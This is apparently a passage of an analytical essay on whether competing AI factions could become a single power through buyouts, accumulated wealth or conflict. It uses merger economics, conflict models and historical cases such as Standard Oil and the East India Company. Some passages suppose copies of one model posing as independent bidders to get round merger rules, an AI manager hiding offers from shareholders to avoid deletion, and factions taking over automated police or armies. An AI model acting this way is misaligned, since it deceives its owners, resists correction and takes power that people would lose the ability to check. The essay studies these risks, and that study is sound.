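A monopoly would still earn more than three competing firms earn together (0.25 against 0.188). But if one firm tries to buy the other two, each rival knows that if it refuses while the other sells, it will have only one competitor left and earn 0.111. Neither will sell for less than that, although each now earns only 0.063. After paying both, the buyer would keep 0.028, less than half of what it earns now.

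| Firms at the start | Buyer's profit before | Cost of all rivals at 1/9 each | Buyer's profit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.139 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.222 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.333 | −0.083 |

This is the holdout problem. Kamien and Zang conclude, under simplifying assumptions, that buyers can monopolise only industries with relatively few firms.

Buying only some of the rivals doesn't avoid the difficulty. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds showed in *Losses from Merger* (1980) that in markets like this one, most mergers reduce the merging firms' combined profit. When two of three firms merge, they cut their combined output from 1/2 to 1/3 to push the price up, and the third firm responds by raising its own output from 1/4 to 1/3. The merged pair's profit falls from 1/8 to 1/9, while the outsider's rises from 1/16 to 1/9. Economists call this the merger paradox. Salant and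 colleagues found that a merger is unprofitable unless at least 80 percent of the firms join. In an industry of ten, nine would have to join.

Even a successful buyout leaves the sellers rich. In the two-firm case, the buyer goes from running half of production to all of it, but its share of the industry's value rises only from 50 to 56 percent, because the seller keeps the rest. A faction that sold its factories for shares or bonds would still have a large claim on future output. If it took cash, it could build new factories, unless it had promised not to.

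### Ways around the holdout

A buyer could make its offer conditional on everyone accepting. In the three-firm case, it might offer each of its two rivals 0.07 on those terms. A rival that refuses goes back to earning 0.063, so it should accept, and the buyer keeps 0.11. Mackay objects that each rival can then block the whole deal and demand extra payment for signing. The last to sign is in the strongest position, since all the others lose their gains if it refuses.

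AI factions that could read each other's code might be better than people at proving that an offer is final. But a seller could use the same method to commit to refusing anything below some high price. Better commitments therefore help whichever side makes them first, which could be the seller.

Another approach is to buy rivals one at a time. The first of the two would sell for 1/16 if it expected no further purchases, and the second for 1/9. The buyer would keep 0.076, more than the 0.063 it began with. With four firms, the same method would narrowly fail, leaving the buyer with 0.036 instead of 0.040. But, as Mackay points out, the later seller gets a much higher price, so owners who expect more purchases will wait. The buyer can't easily convince them that it will stop after the first purchase, because it would then gain from making the second.

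A buyer can get around this by acquiring several firms before anyone learns of the plan, paying the low price for those and the high price only for the rest. AI factions may find this secrecy easier than human buyers do. Two companies with separate shareholders could run copies of a model with one shared goal, and they would look like independent bidders to an owner deciding whether to sell.

Savings from merging can also make a buyout profitable if they are large enough. Suppose each firm in the example has a fixed cost of 0.02, such as the cost of training a model, and a monopolist would pay it only once. Buying two rivals now leaves the buyer with 0.048, compared with 0.043 before the purchase, so the buyout pays. With four firms in the same example, a buyout would pay only if the fixed cost were so high that none of them could make a profit before it.

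The merger paradox also depends on firms competing through quantity. *Mergers under entry* (Pesendorfer, 2005) cites Deneckere and Davidson's finding that when firms sell different products and compete by setting prices, a merger is profitable however many firms there are. Rivals tend to respond to a price rise by raising their own prices instead of increasing output. This model probably describes AI companies better, since they mostly set prices and sell models that differ. The holdout problem is harder to escape, because an independent rival still benefits when its competitors merge and charge more.

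### Buying off newcomers

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in 1982. They argued that a monopolist will pay more than anyone else for a new invention that could create a competitor. In the example, the monopolist earns 1/4, but if a newcomer gets the invention, the two firms will earn 1/9 each. The newcomer would therefore pay up to 1/9, or about 0.111, for it. The monopolist would lose 1/4 minus 1/9, or about 0.139, so it outbids the newcomer, and it gains from doing so even if it never uses the invention. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* explains that in models of this kind, any lead, however small, is enough to keep a rival out.

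The two results are consistent. Both depend on a monopoly earning more than two competitors combined, but Gilbert and Newbery's case has only one possible competitor. A newcomer facing a monopolist has no other sellers to wait for, while several established rivals can each hold out for the higher price that the last one left could get. Buying out rivals therefore works better for keeping a monopoly than for creating one. If one faction ever came to own nearly everything, it could keep that position by buying each challenger while the challenger was still small.

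Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly"*, objects that this conclusion assumes nobody can resell a patent. If resale is possible, whoever is best at research wins the race, and the two sides then have a reason to combine. The industry still ends with one owner, but the newcomer is as likely to buy the monopolist as to be bought by it. For AI factions, this would mean there was a single power, but which faction it was could change whenever someone made a better invention.

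*Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* questions another assumption, that research always succeeds. The economist Jennifer Reinganum argues, as summarised by yyasuda (2011), that a monopolist who invents something only replaces one monopoly with another. If the present monopoly is worth 0.25 and an invention would create a new one worth 0.30, a newcomer would gain 0.30 from inventing it, but the monopolist would gain only 0.05. When a rival might fail anyway, the monopolist has less reason to hurry, so the newcomer may invent it first.

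A steady flow of newcomers is the more practical problem. Pesendorfer imagines an industry in which a new firm enters every period. Two firms that merge earn 1/4 in the first period, 1/9 in the next, when another firm has arrived, then 1/16, and so on, for a total of about 0.645. If they stay separate, the market has one more firm in every period than it would after a merger, but they collect two firms' profits, which total 0.79. Patient owners would therefore refuse the merger, even though it would raise their profits in the first period.

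Pesendorfer finds that mergers become more attractive when firms expect others to follow, because later purchases offset the effect of new firms entering the market. His example is Microsoft, which acquired at least 24 firms between 1988 and 1998. Buying start-ups also encourages people to found them. According to *Acquisitions, Innovation and the Entrenchment of Monopoly* (2026), acquisitions always speed up innovation at first, because inventors work in the hope of a buyout, but can slow it later if each purchase makes the buyer's dominance harder to challenge.

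### The American merger wave

Between 1895 and 1904, a wave of mergers among American manufacturers came close to testing these models. The historian Naomi Lamoreaux counts about 1,800 firms that disappeared into nearly 160 combinations of direct competitors (*The Problem of Bigness*, 2019). At a conservative estimate, about a third of the combinations began with more than 70 percent of their markets, and half with more than 40 percent.

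On the simple theory, few of these deals should have happened. *Factories of Ideas?* (Creanza, 2025) reports that the average consolidation joined 9.8 firms, and an owner in a group of ten has a strong reason to stay out while the other nine merge. Owners were more willing to sell because a depression that began in 1893 had set off severe price wars, and attempts to fix prices by agreement kept collapsing. When share prices recovered at the end of the decade, owners could also exchange their firms for shares in a large new company. Lamoreaux's *Introduction* to her book on the period describes many or all of an industry's competitors merging at once, whereas in most later takeovers a large firm buys small ones. These simultaneous mergers resemble the conditional offer in the three-firm example.

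The sellers seem to have been paid well. Mackay quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner, who says that the organisers of U.S. Steel in 1901 paid so much more than the steel companies' apparent value that many people thought they had defrauded the new company's shareholders. Posner attributes the high price to the monopoly profits everyone expected.

Most of the combinations soon lost their dominant shares. Lamoreaux explains in *The Great Merger Movement in American Business, 1895–1904* that their high prices attracted new firms, and that most of the combinations were less efficient than these newcomers. Only those that could keep newcomers out stayed dominant for long. McCraw and Reinhardt report in *Losing to Win* that even U.S. Steel, which controlled much of the country's iron ore, fell from two-thirds of the market in 1901 to one-third by the 1930s.

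A dominant firm may choose to lose market share. Caves, Fortunato and Ghemawat (1984), in *The Decline of Dominant Firms, 1905–1929*, studied 42 manufacturers that had once dominated their industries. The results largely fit the theory that a dominant firm can make the most money by keeping prices high and giving up its market gradually. A faction that wanted only profit might do the same. One that wanted control would have to make less money, either by keeping its prices low enough to discourage newcomers or by buying them out.

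Creanza's findings are more favourable to size. Among firms that already held patents, those that merged in the wave later produced about four times as many patents a year and six times as many breakthroughs, largely because they set up research laboratories. Across the economy, he estimates that the mergers raised the number of breakthroughs by 13 percent between 1905 and 1940. Breakthroughs rose by about 30 percent in fields close to science, such as chemistry and electronics, and fell by nearly 7 percent in other fields. AI is close to science, so a merged AI faction might well invent faster. But U.S. Steel and its contemporaries show that a firm can do more research and still lose customers.

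The merger wave therefore only partly supports the holdout theory. Owners in many industries agreed to sell, and the combinations failed mainly because outsiders could still build factories. An AI faction that bought its competitors would face the same problem unless it also controlled something newcomers needed, such as chips or electricity.

### Standard Oil and the law

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil found a cheaper way to persuade rivals to sell. Its share of the American petroleum industry rose from about 4 percent to 90 percent during the 1870s. Lamoreaux attributes much of this growth to the railroads that carried the oil. In 1872, they planned to give a chosen group of refiners discounts on their shipments, plus payments for every barrel their competitors shipped. Protests stopped the plan within months, but in the meantime refiners outside the group faced ruin, and Rockefeller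 bought out those in Cleveland at prices they considered too low. He then merged secretly with members of the group in other cities and became large enough to demand continuing discounts.

Firms outside a cartel normally do well, as the merger paradox predicts. Standard Oil reversed this by making independence unprofitable. In the three-firm example, if the buyer's hold over transport cut a lone rival's profit from 0.111 to 0.05, both rivals would sell for 0.05 each and the buyer would keep 0.15. The buyer needs only a supplier willing to favour it, not force or theft. A chipmaker or cloud company could put independent AI factions in a similar position by favouring one faction.

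The government responded slowly. In 1890, Congress passed the Sherman Act, which banned monopolisation and agreements in restraint of trade. Ohio's attorney general won a case against Standard in 1892, but the company moved to New Jersey, reorganised as a holding company and kept its monopoly. The Supreme Court broke it up in 1911, more than 30 years after it had come to dominate the industry. The court also ruled that the government had to show that a company had set out to exclude others from the trade, because size alone was not illegal. In 1914, Congress listed specific forbidden practices in the Clayton Act and created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to police them.

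Early antitrust law may have encouraged mergers. Creanza notes that court rulings from 1895 on banned cartels but left mergers legal, so firms that wanted to restrict output had to merge.

Since the 1970s, American companies have had to notify the government of large mergers and wait before completing them. *Mergers as Monopolization* (Grunes 2023) contrasts this forward-looking review with monopoly law, which examines what a company has already done. The difference would matter a great deal in a fast-growing AI economy. If output doubled every year, a delay as long as Standard Oil's would mean 30 doublings before a monopolist was broken up. Blocking a purchase in advance avoids that delay and is easier than separating two AI systems that have already trained on each other's data.

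Review in advance works less well against a series of small purchases. When a company with 60 percent of a market buys one with 0.5 percent, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rises by 60 points, below the 100 that American agencies treat as significant. Ten such purchases would add more than 600 points. The 2023 guidelines allow the agencies to examine a series of purchases together, and *Acquisitions, Innovation and the Entrenchment of Monopoly* proposes blocking even harmless-looking deals if they would entrench a monopoly over time.

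Kamien and Zang find that a simpler rule, a ban on acquiring more than half of an industry's firms, could completely prevent partial monopolies. The rule would not cover a faction that worked through copies of one model in separately owned companies.

### What AI companies have been buying

The forum comment *AGI companies merging within next 2-3 years inevitable?* forecast mergers among the major AI companies, but replies gave reasons to doubt this. One was that Nvidia seemed to limit how many chips any single company could buy. Another was that if AI became successful enough to justify training systems costing $200 billion, each company might be able to finance its own.

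The large purchases of 2026 are mostly consistent with these doubts. In September, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the model host Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, The Next Web reported. SpaceX, whose AI division makes the Grok models, bought Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Neither deal joined two leading model makers. Holdouts are less of an obstacle to such purchases, because neither Hugging Face nor Cursor was one of a group of identical rivals who would gain by waiting to sell.

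The Cursor deal also showed that a company can lose value when it is sold. OpenAI announced in August that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. Software that offers every company's models is worth less to its customers once one of those companies owns it and the others withdraw theirs.

A merger between the leaders would be much harder to pay for. If OpenAI had bought Anthropic entirely with its own shares at the valuations of spring 2026, Anthropic's owners would have held 53 percent of the combined company.

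Among the leading AI companies, minority stakes are far more common than full purchases. Korinek and Vipra report that Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024. Returns on its first $1 billion were reportedly capped at a hundred times the investment, and anything beyond that would go to OpenAI's non-profit parent. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of the company. Google owns part of Anthropic, although Google's Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude.

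A stake in a rival can weaken competition without giving anyone control. In the two-firm example, if one firm receives a quarter of the other's profits, it loses some of that income whenever it takes sales from its rival. It therefore earns more by producing less, which raises the price by 9 percent. Hanson's proposal for rivals to own shares in each other relies on this effect.

Companies have also found ways to get a business's technology or leading staff without buying the whole company. In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer pays to use a start-up's technology and hires its leading staff. Google did this with the coding company Windsurf in July 2025, for about $2.4 billion. A month earlier, Meta had paid about $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive. A buyer that can approach people one by one doesn't need every shareholder's consent and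 may avoid a merger review.

Regulators have examined these arrangements but mostly let them stand. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff of Inflection, another AI start-up, counted as a merger, but approved it. In March 2025, it found that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but hadn't taken control. FTC staff warned in January 2025 that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers.

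### Whether a purchase unites two factions

All of this theory assumes that whoever buys a firm decides what it does. That is roughly true of a company whose AIs obey its owner. After the sale, the AIs obey the new owner, so the two factions become one.

A buyout may not fully absorb a faction whose AIs have goals of their own. The buyer gets the machines, the contracts and the legal right to change or delete the software. If it keeps the old AIs in charge, the managers of its new division will want something different from what it wants, which brings back the conflicts of interest that Wei Dai expected AI to remove. The seller's AIs might even welcome a takeover that gave them access to a much larger company's systems. If the buyer replaces them with its own AIs, it unites the two businesses but loses whatever the old AIs had learned and couldn't write down.

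The AIs could also bargain over what happens to their goals. A faction with 30 percent of the combined capital might agree to join if the merged group promised to spend 30 percent of its income on what that faction wanted. The merged group would then be one decision-maker with mixed aims, much like the treaty mergers Bostrom describes. The promise would need protection after the sale, because the buyer would own everything the weaker side could have used to enforce it.

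Conflict between owners and managers can also prevent the sale. Lamoreaux found that in nineteenth-century New England, large merged banks were much more profitable than the small ones they replaced, but managers blocked mergers for years because they stood to lose their positions. Shareholders overcame them only after savings institutions had accumulated large holdings of bank shares. An AI manager that expected the buyer to delete it would have a stronger motive to resist than those managers had. Shareholders who relied on it for information might never learn of a good offer.

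## Whether the largest fortune becomes power over everyone else

Suppose one faction has outgrown or bought most of its rivals and lawfully owns 70 percent of the world's capital. The owners of the other 30 percent can still refuse to sell to it, work for it or obey it, so it isn't yet a singleton.

### What a majority owner can buy

Someone who owns 70 percent of a company's shares can choose its directors, who run the whole company, including the part that belongs to other people. Owning 70 percent of the world's capital doesn't give control over the rest in this way, because there is no worldwide shareholder vote.

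How much capital the faction controls therefore depends on how it spreads its money. If it owns its factories outright, it controls only what it owns, which is 70 percent of the world's capital. If it instead holds 51 percent of every company it invests in, it can control about 78 percent while owning 40 percent. The law usually protects minority shareholders, but only if a court will enforce their rights.

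A very rich faction can lawfully buy land, machines and newspapers and hire lobbyists and private guards, but it can't lawfully buy a verdict, an election or the obedience of an army. It can also pay for campaigns to change the law, within whatever limits a country sets. If it kept changing the law until nobody could refuse it anything, it would have become a singleton lawfully.

### Who would enforce the rules

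Today, governments use taxes to pay the people who enforce property rights. Once AIs hold most of the wealth, most of those taxes will have to come from AIs. A state that gets 70 percent of its revenue from one faction may hesitate to prosecute it, although the state can still seize any of the faction's machines on its territory.

Automation would weaken the state's position further. If AI systems do the work of police and soldiers, whoever controls those systems decides which rules are enforced. A faction could gain that control by winning the contracts to supply them. A government could protect itself by buying from several suppliers, but this wouldn't help if they all sold copies of the same model and those copies shared a goal.

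Factions might also enforce rules on each other without a state. Ferejohn, Ginsburg and Holden (2020), in *Arbitration in Anarchy*, describe models in which third parties punish cheats because everyone expects to deal with everyone else again. They object that these models usually assume some parties are strong and others weak without explaining how the strong ones became strong. Among a hundred equal factions, a boycott could ruin a thief, but boycotting a faction with 70 percent of all capital might hurt the boycotters more than their target.

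### How much a lead is worth in a fight

If nobody enforces property rights, the factions are in what the economist Jack Hirshleifer called anarchy, a system in which participants can seize and defend resources with no authority regulating them. His examples include rival states, gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago, and gold miners facing claim jumpers. In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Hirshleifer (1995) argues that such a system can be stable, but only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive.

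A common formula makes the condition on fighting precise. If one side commits resources x and the other commits y, the first side wins with probability x^m/(x^m + y^m), where m measures how decisive conflict is.

| Larger side's resources, relative to the smaller side's | Chance of winning at m = 0.5 | At m = 1 | At m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 59% | 67% | 89% |
| 4 times | 67% | 80% | 98% |
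| 9 times | 75% | 90% | 99.9% |

The same formula can describe how the two sides divide a prize. Suppose each side commits everything it has, and its share of the prize becomes its resources for the next round. If one side starts with twice as much as the other and m is 3, it has 8 times as much after one round and 512 times as much after two. If m is 0.5, its advantage shrinks to 1.4 times as much after one round and 1.2 times after two.

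Nobody has measured m for conflicts between AI factions. It may be low where each side can hide copies of itself in many places, and high where one successful intrusion can disable everything the other side runs. Even if conflict isn't decisive, a small faction fails the survival condition and disappears if its income no longer covers its electricity and replacement hardware.

The formula also rules out peace without arms. If both sides spend nothing on fighting, each gets half, but either could take everything by spending a cent. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer (1989) proposed an alternative in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts rather than their ratio. He thought this version suited conflicts with places to hide, poor information and tired victors, where even a side that doesn't fight keeps something.

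Under the alternative formula, both unarmed peace and submission can last. In one example, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first spends about 66 on the contest, and the second does best to spend nothing and accept about 7 percent of the prize. One faction could therefore come to dominate another without a battle if the weaker one had less at stake.

### Why the poorer side may fight harder

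A rich faction has more to spend on fighting, but it also has more profitable things to do with its money. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), Hirshleifer argued that poorer contenders therefore invest relatively more in conflict and often improve their position. The richer side improves its position only when conflict is decisive enough. He used this to explain why governments redistribute income from rich to poor.

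Heley (2022) sets out the model's equations in a computer version with the same title. Each side divides its resources between production and fighting, and the two sides contest their joint income. In the simplest case, where their outputs are just added together, the original contest formula gives these results.

| Poorer side's share of resources | Its share of income at m = 0.5 | At m = 1 | At m = 3 |
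|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 45% | 21% |
| 10% | 44% | 32% | 10% |

Fighting also wastes resources. With 100 units split 60 to 40 and m at 1, each side spends 25 on fighting. They produce 50 units between them and get 25 each, so both do worse than if they had respected each other's property. But if the split is 80 to 20, the richer side gets about 31 instead of 80, while the poorer side gets 25 instead of 20. A faction that owns most of the world's capital may therefore need property rights more than anyone else.

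The example assumes that all income can be fought over and that the poorer side is united. A majority owner might face hundreds of small factions, each of which would like the others to do the fighting.

*Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about large societies. In its model, many families build up power, which wears away unless they keep investing in it, and they compete in each period for a new supply of resources. The model uses Hirshleifer's alternative formula, under which extra power is worth most to someone closely matched with their opponents, so those who fall behind have less and less reason to keep up. Eventually one family holds all the power, a few share it equally, or all share it equally, but equality among all families can't last once the society is large enough.

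The formula suggests that the number of rivals matters because the gain from a little more power is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of winning. With two equal rivals, p(1 − p) is 0.25, but with a hundred it is about 0.01, and the gain may not cover upkeep. Papazyan adds that his results change if players are very patient, as AI factions might be.

The two models therefore differ on whether weakness makes a faction fight or give up. Hirshleifer's result seems the better guide when a few factions face one leader, and Papazyan's seems better when there are very many factions.

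### When wealth itself is power

The economist James Jordan modeled theft between groups in "Pillage and Property" (2006). In one version, a group's power is its total wealth, and any group can take everything from a poorer group at no cost. Jordan asked which divisions of wealth would last if everyone could foresee what each theft would lead to.

Two factions can keep a 50/50 split, but in a 60/40 split the richer one takes everything. Three equal factions are unstable because any two can rob the third and end with half each. Four equal factions are stable. Three of them could rob the fourth, but if all three gained, the new division would be unstable and one of them would be robbed next, so that one has a reason to defend the fourth. In general, the stable divisions are those in which every faction with any wealth holds all of it, or a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on.

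Rivals may not unite against the leader. If the leader has 40 percent of the money and three rivals have 20 percent each, the three rivals can rob the leader. But the leader and one rival can also rob the other two and end with half each. Both alliances lead to stable divisions, and the model gives no reason to expect one over the other.

The balance is also easily upset. If one of four equal factions grew to 26 percent of the total wealth, it could join with any one of the others to rob the remaining two. Small differences in wealth are less dangerous when attacks use up resources and can fail, as real ones do. Still, a balance of power based on wealth would be hard to maintain among factions competing to change who has how much.

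### Attack time, lag and defence time

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare times instead of resources. In their model, two AIs take equally long to become able to attack or defend, but the second starts later. The first then needs time to prepare an attack, and the second needs time to prepare a defence. A single power results if the attack time is shorter than the second AI's lag plus its defence time.

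Suppose an attack takes 100 days to prepare, a defence takes 50, and the second AI is 51 days behind. The attack comes one day before the defence is ready, so the first AI wins. If scarce resources made both take 50% longer, the attack would take 150 days and the defence would be ready after 126, so both AIs would survive.

Money can change these times, since a rich faction can buy more computing power to plan an attack, but it can also pay for defence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss cybersecurity research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides spend little, because the defender probably won't find the same flaw as the attacker. When both spend a lot, the defender may find nearly all the flaws. Rivals with substantial capital would then be harder to disable than small ones.

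The model fits a world of new AIs better than one of long-established factions, because companies that have competed for years have had time to build defences, even if they started late. The race would restart only if someone invented a new weapon.

The simple version also assumes that the leader always attacks. When Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein drop this assumption, the leader compares the likely results of attacking and of leaving its rival alone. If winning is worth 100 to the leader, peace 60 and a failed attack 20, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 50 percent. If trade raised the value of peace to 80, the chance would have to be above 75 percent. But if the leader expected its rival to overtake it, so that peace was worth only 30, a 13 percent chance would be enough.

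More rivals make an attack less attractive. A faction with a 90 percent chance of disabling each of ten independent rivals has only a 35 percent chance of disabling them all. A faction that isn't sure it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself, since a rival may already be preparing to attack.

The most important omission for competition by money is bargaining. Two factions can usually both do better by dividing what they would otherwise destroy by fighting. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein draw on the political scientist James Fearon for two reasons bargaining might fail: each side has an incentive to exaggerate its strength, and neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. If a weaker faction paid the leader to leave it alone, the payment would make the leader stronger, and the leader could still attack later. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that a leader with much to gain from trade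 might keep its word.

### Taxes, seizure and joint resistance

Governments could act long before anyone attacked. If the leader's capital grew at 8 percent a year and everyone else's at 5 percent, an extra annual tax of about 3 percent on the leader's capital would stop its share from rising, while still letting that capital grow by about 5 percent a year.

A single country would find it difficult to slow the leader's growth with a tax. If the leader's capital is spread evenly over ten countries, a 3 percent tax on that capital in one of them slows its overall growth by only 0.3 percentage points, and the leader can build its next factory elsewhere. Every government would like the others to impose the tax while it attracts the investment.

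Forethought asks whether American AI companies might eventually own most of the world's physical capital even if most production stays abroad. If so, much of their property would stand on land that other governments control, and those governments could seize it. If the companies owned 70 percent of the world's capital, a country where a tenth of that capital was located could seize 7 percent of the world total in a day. But it might get machines without the software or knowledge needed to run them, and it would frighten away other investors. The companies could also protect themselves by keeping essential parts elsewhere.

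Nationalisation by a powerful state would concentrate power further. A government that took over a faction with 70 percent of the world's capital would have both that capital and an army, so it would be closer to a singleton than the faction had been. Breaking up the faction or giving its shares to many owners would avoid this, as long as the pieces didn't keep acting as one.

States and factions could also resist together, though the historical evidence on how well this works is mixed. Levine and Modica (2013), in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, calculate how often one state ruled a whole region. They find that a single state ruled China for about 72 percent of the 2,234 years after 221 BCE, Egypt for 87 percent of 1,617 years of its ancient history, and Persia for 84 percent of 1,201 years.

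India and post-Roman Europe were the main exceptions. Levine and Modica attribute this to outsiders who could interfere from behind strong natural barriers. England had only about 8 percent as many people as continental Europe, but it was protected by the sea and repeatedly supported the weaker side in continental wars. A small power that the leader can't easily reach may therefore do more to prevent domination by a single power than its wealth would suggest. Among AI factions, such a power might be a state with its own chips, power stations and weapons.

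In their model, conflict favours the societies that build the most state power, rather than those with the highest output per person or the happiest citizens. A faction focused on earning money could lose to a poorer one focused on fighting.

### The East India Company

The English East India Company shows how a business can turn wealth into rule and how a state can take that rule away. Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia in 1600. For a century and a half it was mainly a trading company, though it kept forts and soldiers.

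In 1757, the company's army under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. Clive had made a secret deal with one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, who kept his troops out of the fighting and took the throne afterwards. Powerful local bankers supported the plot. Eight years later, after the company won another victory, the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more territory. At its peak the company had about 260,000 troops.

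The company used its money to buy soldiers and allies, but to take power it also needed a battle and a ruler too weak to refuse its demands. It was no longer competing under enforced property rights.

The East India Company was much weaker in London than in India. It nearly went bankrupt in 1772 and asked the government for a loan, and Parliament used the opportunity to start regulating it. In 1784, Parliament put the company's political decisions under a board of ministers. It ended the company's monopoly on most Indian trade in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the company's territories and army.

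The company couldn't use its army to resist any of this. Its directors and most of its shareholders lived in Britain, and its legal existence depended on a charter that Parliament could change. An AI faction that depended on one government for its courts, chips and electricity would be in a similar position. A faction with machines in many countries and no human shareholders would be less vulnerable to any one government. The company was also much poorer than Britain, whereas a faction with 70 percent of the world's capital would be richer than any state that tried to control it.

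### Whether fear would end peaceful competition early

A faction that expects to be outgrown may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Suppose it has 45 percent of the resources today and expects to have 20 percent in ten years. If m is 3, its chance of winning would fall from 35 percent to less than 2 percent. If m is 0.5, its chance would fall only from 47 to 33 percent, so it would have less reason to fight now.

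If conflict is decisive, the largest fortune can give its owner control over the other factions, but they then have a strong reason to attack the owner, or to tax or confiscate the fortune, before it grows that large. If conflict isn't decisive, they have less reason to strike early, but the largest fortune also gives less control. Both cases weaken the argument for a peaceful route to a single power. Peaceful competition is most likely to end in rule by one faction if the others don't see it coming, can't agree on a response, or give up.

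*Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2007) notes that caring more about the distant future can lead rivals to open conflict instead of a settlement. Suppose two equal factions produce 100 a year between them. In peace, each spends 20 on arms and keeps 30. A war destroys half of the 60 they would have kept, and the winner takes the other 30. In each later year, the winner keeps all 100 because it needs no arms.

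With an even chance of winning, each faction expects 15 from war this year and 50 in every later year, compared with 30 a year from peace. A faction that cares only about this year prefers peace, but one that cares equally about next year prefers war, because it expects 65 from war over the two years and 60 from peace. AI factions that don't age and barely discount the future would have more reason to fight than human rulers do. They would still prefer peace if they were unwilling to risk losing everything.

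In this example, the only advantage of war is no longer having to pay for arms. If both factions could verify that the other had disarmed, each would keep 50 a year in peace, and war would gain them nothing more. AIs that can inspect each other's code might verify disarmament better than governments have. But a disarmament treaty doesn't protect a faction from a rival that is getting richer, because the rival can rearm later with a much larger budget. To reassure the others, the richest faction would have to accept a limit on its share of capital, or give them some control over its assets that it couldn't take back.

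How fast a faction grows determines how long others can wait before acting. Parliament began to regulate the East India Company eight years after it gained the right to tax Bengal. If a faction with 40 percent of the world's capital doubled its capital relative to everyone else's each year, it would have more than 99 percent after eight years. Its rivals would have to act on forecasts, and they might start a war over a lead that would have faded by itself.
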